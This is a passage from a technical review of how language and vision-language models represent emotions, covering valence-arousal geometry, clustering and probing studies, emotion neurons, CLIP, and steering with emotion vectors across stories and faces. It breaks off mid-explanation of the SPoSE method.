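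A V-shaped arrangement could be a problem for methods that treat emotions as straight directions, because the route from grief to joy through neighbouring emotions would be longer than the straight line between them. Choi and Weber divided the length of such routes by the straight-line distance, and most of the ratios in Gemma fell between 1.00 and 1.80. When they placed all the emotions on a single line, following the bend kept neighbouring emotions together noticeably better than ignoring it. With two or more dimensions, it made almost no difference. They conclude that the space is "almost Euclidean", so straight directions remain a good approximation.

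Choi and Weber also found that the variation was spread over many dimensions, effectively about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma. Their measure of distance, the accuracy of a classifier at telling two emotions apart, exaggerates this number and therefore the contrast with the two large axes in Claude. Gemma's classifiers averaged more than 90% accuracy, so most pairs of emotions were about equally far apart, and 20 points at equal distances from one another need 19 dimensions. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, it can't reflect that joy is further from grief than from gratitude once the classifier separates both pairs almost perfectly. Choi and Weber report that their main findings held with cosine distances, which have no such limit in practice.

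### Does the match support Russell's theory?

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the two axes in Claude particularly surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors, would produce something similar from their stories or even from the emotion words alone. They present the result as a sanity check that Claude's vectors contain meaningful information about emotion, a more modest claim than that it supports a psychological theory.

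Older research on words supports their view. *The principal components of meaning, revisited* recounts that Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum were the first to look for the principal components of meaning in human judgements. In work published in 1957, they had people rate words, not just emotion words, on scales between opposites such as good and bad, or fast and slow. The main dimensions were evaluation, potency and activity. Evaluation and activity are close to valence and arousal, the two dimensions of affect that Russell described in 1980.

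Computers can recover part of this structure from word patterns alone. In *The principals of meaning*, Hollis and Westbury (2016) studied the skip-gram model, which gives each word one fixed vector by learning which other words tend to occur near it. They found that the model organised meaning mainly by affective distinctions. According to Hollowell's summary, valence was among the leading components but arousal was not. Yet Hollis and Westbury also cite work that accurately predicted human ratings of both from word co-occurrence. Simple word vectors therefore resemble Llama in that valence is prominent without any fitting to human ratings, while researchers can recover arousal by fitting a model to ratings of it.

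Hollowell separated the effect of word choice from the effect of context in Gemma 2 27B. Before the first layer, the model looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding. Hollowell averaged the embeddings for the same stories, which ignores word order, and built emotion vectors from those averages.

| Gemma 2 27B | Valence, embeddings | Valence, layer 31 | Arousal, embeddings | Arousal, layer 31 |
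|---|---|---|---|---|
| After removing variation found in neutral text | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Without that step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Hollowell concludes from the first row that valence is largely present in the vocabulary, while the network's layers have to compute arousal. The contrast is much weaker in the second row, where both correlations start low and rise by similar amounts. Either way, word choice accounts for some of the circumplex, and the layers add a good deal to it.

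The human ratings in this comparison are also judgements about words. Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell used ratings from 1977, in which 300 people scored 151 emotion terms on Osgood-type scales. The other comparisons of open models with human ratings of valence and arousal also relied mainly on ratings of words. Russell's circle itself began with a list of emotions too long to handle. In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), Russell remembers sketching the circle on a chalkboard as an undergraduate, using only intuition to place similar emotions near each other. The word-sorting studies came later. A correlation of 0.81 therefore shows that a model trained on text and people who rate words arrange the same vocabulary in much the same way.

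A defender of Russell could reply that emotion words have this structure because feelings do, citing the self-reports and ratings of faces that Barrett and Russell relied on. People presumably developed these words to describe how they felt, so a model could learn the structure of feelings from language.

That may be true, but the models provide no independent evidence for it. People may instead classify almost everything as good or bad and as active or passive, because those distinctions are useful, and apply the same habit to emotions. A model trained on their writing would end up with the same two axes. Both explanations predict the geometry about equally well, so finding it in another language model should not make anyone much more confident in either.

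## Do language models keep specific emotions apart?

Valence and arousal can't show whether a language model distinguishes fear from nervousness, because both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Psychologists call a person's ability to make such distinctions emotional granularity. Someone with low granularity might only report feeling bad, rather than ashamed, lonely or worried. Language models' activations contain enough information to separate many specific emotions, but the representations of similar emotions overlap heavily, and the most prominent division is between pleasant and unpleasant ones.

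Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, measured granularity in seven open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used 36,308 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, each with a single label, either one of 27 emotions or neutral. They also grouped the 28 labels into seven categories (Ekman's six emotions plus neutral) and four sentiment classes (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral).

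### Naming, clustering and probing

The simplest test is whether a model can name the emotion in a comment. Without a list to choose from, the models gave the annotators' label for only 8.2 to 16.1% of comments. Many of their answers weren't among the 28 labels. For example, the annotators labelled "Btw–I love your flair!" as love, but the smallest Llama model answered "Positive Emotional State". When the prompt listed all 28 labels, the six larger models reached 20.6 to 26.5%. A model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 35%, because 12,823 of the comments have that label. The models must therefore have assigned an emotion to many comments that the annotators labelled neutral.

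A model can also output the wrong word for an emotion it has represented well. To examine the activations directly, Iyer and colleagues asked each model to identify the emotion in a comment and recorded the activation at the last position of the prompt. They then grouped these activations with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups, without using the emotion labels, and keeps the squared distances within each group as small as possible.

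In every model, the groups were most clearly separated when there were only two, one with mostly positive comments and the other with mostly negative ones. Using these groups to classify comments as positive or negative gives a balanced accuracy of .783 to .837, where .5 would mean no relation. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not divide neatly between the two groups. With 28 groups, agreement with the 28 labels peaked at only .171 to .213, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groupings.

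Linear probes gave a more favourable result. Iyer and colleagues' probes scored between .360 and .404 on macro F1, while random guessing among the 28 labels would score below .04. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a label's comments that the probe finds with the share of its guesses for that label that are right. Macro F1 averages this over all the labels, so grief counts as much as neutral.

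Clusters and probes can disagree because a distinction may be reliable but small. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the first for valence and the second for the difference between fear and nervousness. Two fearful comments are at (−10, 1) and (−4, 1), and two nervous ones are at (−10, −1) and (−4, −1). Grouping the comments by how unpleasant they are gives a total squared distance of 4 from the group centres, while grouping them by emotion gives 36. K-means therefore groups them by unpleasantness and mixes fear with nervousness. A probe can use the second number alone to separate the two emotions perfectly.

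| Measure | 28 labels | 7 families | 4 sentiment classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming from a list, six larger models (macro F1) | .208–.289 | .329–.366 | .351–.433 |
| Linear probe, all seven models (macro F1) | .360–.404 | .514–.556 | .623–.654 |
| Clusters needed for 95% of the best agreement | 13–17 | 3–6 | 2–4 |

The scores rise from left to right partly because it is easier to choose among fewer options. Iyer and colleagues checked this for naming by converting each model's choice among 28 labels to the matching sentiment class. In five of the six larger models, the converted choices scored at least as well as the answers the model gave when asked for the sentiment class directly. The naming scores therefore don't show that the models represent emotion coarsely. The clusters are better evidence of this, since k-means needs far fewer clusters to recover the broad groupings than to recover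 the full list of labels.

Iyer and colleagues call this pattern "overcompression", but they suggest the fine distinctions may lie along gradients that k-means can't capture. A smooth range of comments from very unpleasant to very pleasant would also divide most easily into two halves, so the two clusters are compatible with semantic space theory, in which emotions blend into their neighbours.

The agreement scores also depend heavily on the prompt and on which tokens the activations are taken from. In the smallest Llama model, the best agreement with the 28 labels fell from .171 to .106 when the prompt contained only the comment, without a request to identify the emotion. When Iyer and colleagues kept the request but averaged the activations over the comment's tokens, agreement fell to .045. The higher scores come from a model that is about to answer a question about emotion, so they may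 overstate how clearly models separate emotions in ordinary conversation.

### Which emotions run together

Labels for related emotions overlap more than labels for unrelated ones. With 28 clusters, two comments with the same label landed in the same cluster 14.0 to 17.6% of the time. The rate was 5.0 to 6.0% for different labels from one family, such as fear and nervousness, and 2.7 to 3.1% for labels from different families. Within each model, different labels from the same family shared clusters 1.7 to 2.2 times as often as labels from different families. This effect was stable when Iyer and colleagues changed the k-means settings but much less consistent with another clustering method, which also used a different measure of distance.

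In every model, fear and nervousness were among the three most overlapping of the 378 pairs of labels. Embarrassment and remorse were always in the top seven, and grief and sadness in the top eleven. Anger and disgust also overlapped more than the average pair, although they belong to different families.

People confuse some of these labels too. Iyer and colleagues note that GoEmotions annotators agreed relatively poorly about nervousness, and that the dataset's creators also found broad sentiment groupings in the human judgements. The study kept only comments with one final label, so it couldn't compare the models' overlaps with disagreements between annotators. The models separate emotions less finely than the list of labels does, but perhaps no less finely than the annotators did. To find out, researchers would need people to sort the same comments by similarity. Even then, the labels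 would record what annotators saw in a comment, which may differ from what its writer felt.

Some labels are also very rare, with only 39 comments labeled grief, 51 pride, 85 nervousness and 88 relief. The researchers tested their probes on 15% of the comments, which would include about six labeled grief, so one comment changes the share of grief comments a probe finds by about 17 percentage points. The ranking of fear and nervousness is based on more comments, but it is still less reliable than the pattern across whole families.

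The probes also had to choose among all 28 labels at once, so their scores don't show how well a probe could separate fear from nervousness alone. Choi and Weber trained pairwise classifiers on Gemma-2-9B that separated most emotions well, but only on comments that the model had labelled correctly, which excludes many of the hard cases. They also tried Qwen and Llama models but dropped them because the models recognised sentiment too poorly. In the study by Iyer and colleagues, however, probes on Qwen and Llama models identified the 28 labels at least as well as probes on Gemma models. A model that is bad at naming emotions can therefore still have information about them in its activations.

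### Ten clusters in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues also used k-means, but on the 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ten clusters, the groups were easy to recognise. One contained joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. They tried several numbers of clusters and chose to present ten, so the result doesn't show that Claude has ten natural kinds of emotion.

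This result doesn't conflict with the two clusters in the smaller models. Averaging many stories for each of Claude's vectors cancels out many differences in topic and wording, while Iyer and colleagues clustered single comments. When they averaged the comments for each label, they found much more than a single axis. They calculated the share of variance p along each principal component of the 28 averages and combined the shares into an effective number of dimensions:

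D = exp(−Σ p ln p).

If n components have equal shares, D equals n. The maximum for 28 centred averages is 27. In the seven models, D was roughly 8 to 12 at the layers where clusters matched the labels best. Noise in the averages for rare labels may have raised D somewhat, but values this high are hard to reconcile with a model that represents only valence and arousal.

Claude's vectors for fear and nervousness, for example, overlap but are not identical. Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied each vector by the matrix that turns Claude's final activations into scores for the next token. The "afraid" vector most boosted tokens such as "panic", "terror" and "paran", and the "nervous" vector most boosted tokens such as "nervous" and "anxiety". Both boosted "trem", as in "tremble".

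### A tree of emotion words

Specific emotions can also be arranged as branches of broader ones. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for such a hierarchy in language models' output probabilities instead of their activations. GPT-4o wrote 5,000 sentences with varied emotions. The researchers added "The emotion in this sentence is" to the end of each one and recorded the probability that a model gave to each of 135 emotion words as the next word.

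For every pair of words, they multiplied the two words' probabilities for each sentence and added up the products. Suppose the total for "optimism" and "joy" is 6, the total for "optimism" with all words is 10, and the total for "joy" with all words is 40. "Joy" then accounts for 60% of the total for "optimism", but "optimism" accounts for only 15% of the total for "joy". If 60% is above a chosen threshold, "optimism" becomes a branch of "joy".

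GPT-2, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced no meaningful tree. Llama 3.1 produced deeper trees with more words as it grew from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters. Okawa and colleagues compared the clusters in these trees with a wheel of emotions that psychologists had derived from human judgements. The correlation rose from 0.38 at 8 billion parameters to 0.64 at 70 billion, then fell to 0.51 at 405 billion.

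Even the largest model chose the intended word only 15.2% of the time when it read longer scenarios that GPT-4o had written for each of the 135 words. After the researchers sorted the words into six broad groups, its accuracy was 87.1%. The list has 37 words for kinds of sadness and 33 for kinds of joy, so many of the wrong answers were probably close to the right one.

These results make it risky to generalise from small models. Iyer and colleagues found no consistent effect of size between 1 and 9 billion parameters, but the trees changed a good deal above that range. Much larger models may also have more distinct clusters for single comments, though the trees can't show this because they are built from word probabilities. Okawa and colleagues also clustered the models' internal representations. Those clusters became more detailed in larger models but did not match the psychological groups.

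Okawa and colleagues also applied the method to 126 words for wine aromas, and Llama 405B reproduced the main categories of an aroma wheel that wine tasters use. A hierarchy of emotion words may therefore come from a general ability to relate specific words to broader ones.

### Neurons and circuits for single emotions

A model could also keep emotions apart by using different components for each. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this in two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (2025). They used about 294,000 short dialogues that Google's Gemini had written, each to convey one of Ekman's six emotions. The neurons they studied are units in each layer's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each token separately.

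The researchers calculated what share of each neuron's activity went to each of the six emotions, then measured the entropy of those shares. Entropy is 0 if a neuron responds to only one emotion and about 1.79 if it responds equally to all six. They labelled the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as emotion neurons. Any network has a most selective 1%, so finding such a group proves little. A better test is whether the model depends on those neurons.

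Masking the neurons for a single emotion had uneven effects. In the 8B model, masking the disgust neurons reduced accuracy on disgust from 96.1% to 37.2%, but masking the happiness neurons hardly affected accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, masking the disgust neurons made almost no difference to accuracy on disgust, but masking the surprise neurons reduced accuracy on surprise from 93.2% to 73.8%.

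Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons take over when a group is missing. They may be right, but they did not report masking the same number of random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to the chosen group. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes counterintuitive results as a weakness of conventional masking. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a more regular pattern in three models that process speech. Switching off the neurons for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion.

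*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did include random controls. The researchers studied how Llama-3.2-3B expresses Ekman's six emotions, rather than how it recognises them. They told the model to reply to 480 short descriptions of everyday events, such as a manager praising or rejecting a report, once in each of the six emotions. To cancel out the subject of each event, they subtracted the average activation across its six replies from the activation for each reply. They then ranked neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) by how much each contributed to an emotion's direction.

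Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the score along the emotion's direction, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues assembled the most important parts into a circuit for each emotion. When they amplified a circuit without asking the model for any emotion, 99.65% of replies had the intended tone, according to ratings by GPT-4o-mini that the researchers checked by hand.

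Wang and colleagues found that the circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (average overlap .056) but many attention heads (.454). The model seems to gather emotional context through shared heads and produce each emotion with mostly separate neurons. Lee and colleagues found much more neuron overlap for some pairs, with anger and disgust sharing 48% of their neurons in the 8B model. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of choosing neurons, so neither figure is a general measure of separation. Centring also pushes the six directions apart, which may have lowered the overlap in Wang and colleagues' study.

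In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used people's own accounts of events and the emotions those people had reported, 13 in all. In ten open models, they copied internal activity from one account into the processing of another and checked whether the predicted emotion changed accordingly. Copying the output of the attention heads worked mainly in the middle layers, for example layers 9 to 11 of the 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. That is also roughly where a probe's accuracy stopped improving.

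Tak and colleagues also found directions for appraisals, such as whether someone else caused an event. Adding that direction at layer 9 made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it made "guilt" more common. Both emotions are unpleasant, so the model seems to separate them partly by who is responsible, as appraisal theory predicts. However, the study analysed only the accounts for which the model's answer matched the writer's, which were at least 2,700 of 6,800 per model. This probably made the emotions look more distinct than they are.

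### Are Ekman's six emotions special?

None of these studies shows that Ekman's six emotions have a special status in language models. Both Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues looked only for those six, so their results don't show whether the same methods would find equally good neurons or circuits for jealousy, relief or embarrassment. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that neurons for such emotions may exist.

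The broader studies don't single out Ekman's six emotions either. The family structure that Iyer and colleagues found is real but weak, and k-means recovered most of it with three to six clusters rather than seven. The six main groups in the wheel that Okawa and colleagues used are love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. Love isn't one of Ekman's six, and disgust has no separate group in the wheel.

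Anger and disgust are especially hard to reconcile with a theory of separate families. They overlap in the clusters of Reddit comments and share many neurons in both Llama 3.1 models. When Lee and colleagues masked the neurons for one, most of the model's wrong answers were the other. Wang and colleagues also found the two close together in Llama-3.2-3B, along with fear and sadness. Ekman's theory could allow for some confusion between them, since people often feel both anger and disgust about the same event, but it would predict clearer gaps between families than any of these models has.

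## Do models that see images learn the same emotions as models that read?

Language models learn about emotion from text, in which writers often name or describe what people feel. A network trained only on labelled photographs of objects gets no such descriptions, yet it can still develop neurons that distinguish pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones. The evidence for specific emotions comes from models trained on both images and text. These models represent an emotion in partly the same way in stories and in pictures, and the representations depend a good deal on which pictures the researchers use.

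### From objects to captions

In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, a network trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They showed it pictures from two standard sets, which people had rated for pleasantness, and measured each neuron's response to the pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. Every neuron responds most to one of these categories, if only by chance, so they looked for neurons that responded most to the same category in both sets. They found more of these than chance would produce, and selectivity for the categories increased in deeper layers. In an untrained copy with random weights, selectivity was low and did not increase with depth.

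The researchers then gave the network a new final layer, which they trained to recognise each category. Switching off the "unpleasant" neurons in the most affected layer reduced the F1 score for unpleasant pictures from 0.62 to 0.13 in one of the sets, while amplifying them raised it to 0.69. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The gains from amplification are somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the best strength for each layer and reported the best layer.

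Pleasant and unpleasant photographs probably show different things, such as puppies and wounds. A network that recognises objects could therefore tell the two kinds of photograph apart without anything like a concept of emotion. The study didn't test whether VGG-16 distinguishes fear from anger.

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, was trained to match images with their captions. One half processes images and the other processes text. Goh, Olah and colleagues found dozens of emotion neurons in the image half (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). One responds to smiles and to pictures of the word "joy". Another responds to surprised faces, even mostly hidden ones, and to pictures of the text "OMG!" Some also respond to drawings and animals.

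This sensitivity to written words can cause the model to misclassify images. When Goh and colleagues printed "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. High activity in the happiness neuron could likewise come from a smiling person or from a poster with the word "joy" on it.

English has more emotion words than CLIP has emotion neurons, so the model has to combine neurons. If x lists the activity of the image neurons and t is the vector for a text, the score for the pair is approximately

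score = xᵀWt / (|x| |t|),

where W is a matrix learned in training. For a fixed text such as "I feel jealous", Wt gives a weight for each image neuron. Goh and colleagues looked for the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion word and removed some irrelevant ones by hand. Jealousy came out as "success" plus "grumpy", boredom as "relaxed" plus "grumpy", and intimacy as "soft smile" plus "heart" minus "sick". Some psychologists describe complex emotions as blends of basic ones, but success and relaxation aren't among Ekman's six. Other combinations reflect stereotypes. "Pressured", for example, drew on a neuron for Asian culture.

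When the researchers summarised the weights for all the emotion words with two factors, the factors roughly matched valence and arousal. Seven factors nearly matched a familiar list (happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry), but with a group related to affection in place of disgust. Because the weights start from sentences, and the emotion words came from a list that psychologists had already used to build "feeling wheels", the match is more evidence about emotion words than about pictures.

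CLIP, like language models, can represent a concept without a dedicated neuron. OpenAI reported that the model could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no neuron for the city.

### Stories and faces in the same model

Newer vision-language models divide an image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers like those used for text tokens, and process the patches and text in the same layers. Researchers can therefore compare emotion vectors from pictures directly with those from stories.

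Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, applied the Anthropic procedure to Ekman's six emotions in three models with about 8 billion parameters each: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. They applied it separately to three sets of stories by different language models, two collections of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), and two sets of computer-generated pictures, one of portraits and one of scenes that evoke an emotion. For images, they averaged over image patches instead of story tokens.

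The image vectors contain useful information about emotion. In Qwen3-VL, comparing AffectNet faces with the six vectors gave the annotators' label 51.4% of the time, slightly more often than asking the model directly (47.6%). But within each model, the average cosine between story and image vectors for the same emotion was 0.15 to 0.31, compared with 0.60 to 0.71 between vectors from two sets of stories.

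These cosines are low but well above chance. The models' activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that size the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

Xing and colleagues also tested whether the six emotions have similar relationships to one another in stories and in pictures. If they do, a rotation should roughly line up the story vectors with the image vectors. But with thousands of dimensions, a rotation can line up almost any two sets of six vectors. When the researchers fitted one to all six pairs, the average cosine reached 0.86 even with random vectors in place of the image vectors. They therefore fitted the rotation to five emotions and measured the cosine for the sixth.

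In the 27 comparisons without RAF-DB, the cosine for the left-out emotion averaged 0.29 to 0.53. It was always higher than before the rotation and clearly higher than with shuffled emotion labels. This control matters because centring makes the six vectors depend on one another, so the other five already contain some information about the sixth. In the nine comparisons with RAF-DB, the average was only 0.08 to 0.21. Only four did clearly better than with shuffled labels, and the rotation made the match worse in eight.

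### How different vectors can have the same effect

Xing and colleagues then added emotion vectors, scaled to half the average length of an activation, to the image patches while a model processed an image of a face. They asked the model how the person felt and measured the change in the log-probability of the matching emotion word.

| Model | Vector from AffectNet faces | Vector from stories |
|---|---|---|
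| Qwen3-VL | +4.96 | +4.77 |
| InternVL3.5 | +2.19 | +1.88 |
| Ministral-3 | +1.29 | +1.20 |

An increase of 4.96 in log-probability makes a word about 140 times as likely. Random vectors of the same length changed the log-probability by at most 0.19. The story vectors were therefore nearly as effective as the image vectors, despite the low cosines between them.

Story and image vectors for fear can point in different directions and still have the same effect on which emotion a model names. Suppose an activation has three numbers: one for fear in general, one for details of frightening stories and one for details of frightened faces. The story vector for fear is (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the image vector is (0.5, 0, 0.87). Both have a length of about 1, so their cosine is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the later layers use only the first number to name an emotion, adding either vector has the same effect,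 because both raise that number by 0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the real vectors work like this. Xing and colleagues aligned the models, then averaged the emotion vectors from all the models and sources to find a shared space of at most five dimensions. They then split Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors into the part inside this space and the part outside it. The inside part raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 5.14, and the outside part by only 0.68. The average included these same AffectNet vectors, which may have slightly increased the inside part's effect.

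The vectors do more than make emotion words more likely. The image vectors for fear and anger also made Qwen3-VL more likely to choose "dangerous" when asked to pick between "safe" and "dangerous". Steering changed the model's answer about emotion for 47% of faces on average, but its answer about gender for only 2%. It also changed what the model said about the feelings of the assistant and of an absent third person, though less than for the person in the picture.

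A word that starts with a very low probability can become 100 times as likely without becoming the top answer. Adding the disgust vector made "disgusted" the top answer for 32 of 3,500 photographs (0.9%), while each of the other five vectors made its own emotion word the top answer for 14 to 60% of the images it was tested on. Removing all the variation along the six vectors reduced Qwen3-VL's accuracy on selected AffectNet faces from 98.6% to 78.1%, so the model uses these directions but doesn't depend on them entirely.

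### The pictures matter more than the model

Xing and colleagues compared whole arrangements of emotions using representational similarity analysis. Like Jeong's comparison of text models, this is a rank correlation across all pairs of emotions, of which there were 15 here. The median correlation was 0.95 for the same source in two different models and 0.66 for two different sources in the same model.

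RAF-DB accounts for much of this difference. Its median correlation with the other sources was 0.04. The median among the remaining six was 0.75, which is still lower than the agreement between models. Some of the agreement between models may arise because InternVL3.5 uses a language model based on Qwen3. But Ministral-3 comes from a different family, and its arrangements were also close to those of the other two.

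Most of the sources place disgust near anger and fear near surprise, but RAF-DB places disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. Among the 50 RAF-DB photographs that scored highest on Qwen3-VL's disgust vector, annotators had labelled only 4 as disgust, compared with 23 as happiness and 22 as neutral. The vector still contained information about disgust, because comparing all six scores identified 60% of the disgusted faces.

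All three models show this shift, so it must come largely from the photographs. RAF-DB is the smallest source, but its size probably isn't the cause, since random AffectNet samples of similar size agreed with the stories about as well as all of AffectNet did. Xing and colleagues suggest that the two collections emphasise different visual forms of the same emotion, but they haven't identified the features responsible. If disgust can be close to either anger or happiness in the same model, researchers describing the geometry of emotion need to specify which pictures or texts they used.

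The source also affects how well the first two principal components match human ratings of valence and arousal. The table gives the average correlation across the three models, ignoring its sign.

| Source | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by Gemini | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Stories by Qwen3-Max | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Stories by Qwen3-VL | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| AffectNet faces | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| RAF-DB faces | 0.53 | 0.89 |
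| Generated portraits | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Generated scenes | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Correlations across only six emotions can be high by chance. The smallest correlation that is significant at the 5% level is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2),

where n is the number of emotions and t is the critical value of the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With n = 6 and t = 2.776, r is about 0.81. Of the 21 combinations of model and source, 14 exceed this for valence. Only three clearly exceed it for arousal, all with RAF-DB, and a fourth is almost exactly at the threshold. The combinations aren't independent either, because the three models processed the same material.

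RAF-DB has the best match for arousal, the worst for valence and the most unusual arrangement overall, so agreement with one human axis does not reliably indicate how well the rest of the geometry matches. The two Qwen models wrote their stories from the same instructions, but the match for arousal was 0.28 with one model's stories and 0.80 with the other's. Van der Ben and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the choice of stories in text-only models.

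The kind of picture also matters when there are no faces. In *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from Japanese adults for 1,544 photographs of places such as offices, cafés and shrines, with no people or text in them. A regression on CLIP's image vectors explained about 87% of the variance in valence and 81% in arousal in images not used to fit it. Valence was still organised more coherently than arousal, and the organisation differed from that for a set of general photographs. Different people rated the two sets, so this difference may not be due only to the pictures.

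### Moving emotion vectors between models

The numbers in an activation have no standard order or meaning across networks. Ministral-3's vector for fear therefore has a cosine of about zero with Qwen3-VL's, and adding it to Qwen3-VL has almost no effect. To translate between the two, Xing and colleagues showed both models 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a general collection of pictures of objects, and found the rotation that best matched their activations, without using any emotion labels.

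The rotation raised the average cosine similarity between matching AffectNet vectors from zero to 0.47. The translated vectors increased the log-probability of the matching emotion in Qwen3-VL by 3.33. Untranslated vectors increased it by 0.04, and Qwen3-VL's own vectors by 4.96. Vectors translated with a rotation fitted to neutral faces increased it by 4.11.

The researchers also translated the vectors they had averaged across the three models into a fourth model, Gemma-3-12B, which was not included in the average. At a lower steering strength, these vectors raised the log-probability by 3.35 to 3.59, nearly as much as Gemma's own vectors (3.66). The positions of emotions relative to ordinary visual content must therefore be similar in all four models. The models probably didn't develop this similarity independently, because each learned to describe images in human language and their training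 data may overlap.

### Neurons for voices and faces

*Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared faces with speech in three models that accept both. For anger, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral state, the researchers selected the 0.5% of feed-forward neurons that fired most selectively for each category, once with podcast speech and once with AffectNet faces. The speech and face sets had few neurons in common, but they usually overlapped more for the same emotion than for different ones.

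The researchers then switched off the neurons they had found with speech while a model processed faces, and vice versa. The table shows the average accuracy on the matching emotion before and after.

| Model | Faces, with speech neurons off | Speech, with face neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 60.5% → 42.4% | 35.9% → 27.3% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.0% → 58.7% | 27.5% → 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.6% → 41.4% | 36.9% → 29.6% |

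Switching off the selected neurons changed accuracy on the other emotions by about one percentage point or less. Switching off random neurons also changed accuracy by no more than about one point. Amplifying the selected neurons improved recognition of the matching emotion by 2 to 7 points.

The effect is consistent, but accuracy on speech was low to begin with, given that guessing among five options would give 20%. Both tasks offered the same five options, so the shared neurons may help choose a category rather than perceive emotion in a voice or a face. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the options and had the models answer with a letter, which rules out neurons that favour one letter, but they accept that neurons in the late layers may still reflect the decision. The models could also use the words in the podcast speech instead of the speaker's tone of voice. In the group's earlier study, *Discovering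 and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, neurons transferred only partly even from one speech dataset to another.

### How labelled faces shape the result

Xing and colleagues chose Ekman's six emotions because both collections of faces use them. Averaging the faces with each label produces six vectors whether or not faces fall into six natural groups. So neither this study nor the neuron studies limited to the same six can show that these six emotions are special.

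The computer-generated portraits depend even more on emotion categories. Their prompts asked for a person "feeling" a named emotion with an "expressive face", so the image generator probably drew the expression usually captioned with that word. In all three models, these portraits matched the stories best on the left-out emotion, and the real faces in RAF-DB matched worst. Some of the agreement between text and images may therefore come from a stereotype that writers and illustrators share, but not all of it can, because the real faces in AffectNet also matched the stories.

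Choosing only clear examples can strengthen the categories further. Zhao and colleagues selected neurons using only voices and faces that the models had recognised correctly, and Xing and colleagues tested steering mainly on faces the models had labelled correctly. When Xing and colleagues recalculated the AffectNet vectors from only the faces that Qwen3-VL recognised, the correlation with human valence in InternVL3.5 rose from 0.56 to 0.98. With random samples of the same size, it stayed at 0.56. But the same kind of filtering worsened the match with human ratings for one set of stories.

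CLIP is a more open test, because Goh and colleagues examined its neurons first and named them afterwards. They found neurons for sleepiness, evil and pouting as well as for happiness and shock, which doesn't look like Ekman's list. Researchers could test newer models similarly, using both clear and ambiguous faces that many people had described in their own words. Ambiguous faces are probably common, since Qwen3-VL gave the annotators' label for fewer than half of the AffectNet faces when asked directly.

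## Do models' emotion maps match human judgements and brain activity?

When researchers sort photographs by emotion label before computing vectors, the labels limit which emotions they can find. Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, instead asked models to compare video clips and used millions of their choices to build maps of emotion. The maps broadly agree with human ratings. The video model's map also matched brain activity better than the ratings did, but the study's design leaves several possible explanations.

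The researchers used 2,180 of the clips Cowen and Keltner had collected. In each trial, a model received three clips and picked the one whose emotional effect differed most from the other two. Qwen2-VL 7B, a vision-language model, made 7.1 million choices based on the clips themselves. Llama 3.1 70B, which handles only text, made 5.5 million based on human-written descriptions of the clips. In early tests, Qwen2-VL tended to pick the last clip regardless of its content, so the researchers rearranged the prompt until the model picked each position about equally often.

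The method's main appeal is that it doesn't give the models a list of emotions. But the prompt first told them to describe their "evoked emotional response" to each clip, so they probably put emotion words to the clips before comparing them.

### From one choice to 30 numbers

An algorithm called SPoSE turns the choices into a map by giving each clip 30 numbers, none of them negative. To measure how similar two clips are, it multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results. If x(i), x(j) and x(k) are the numbers for three clips, the probability that the model groups i with j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

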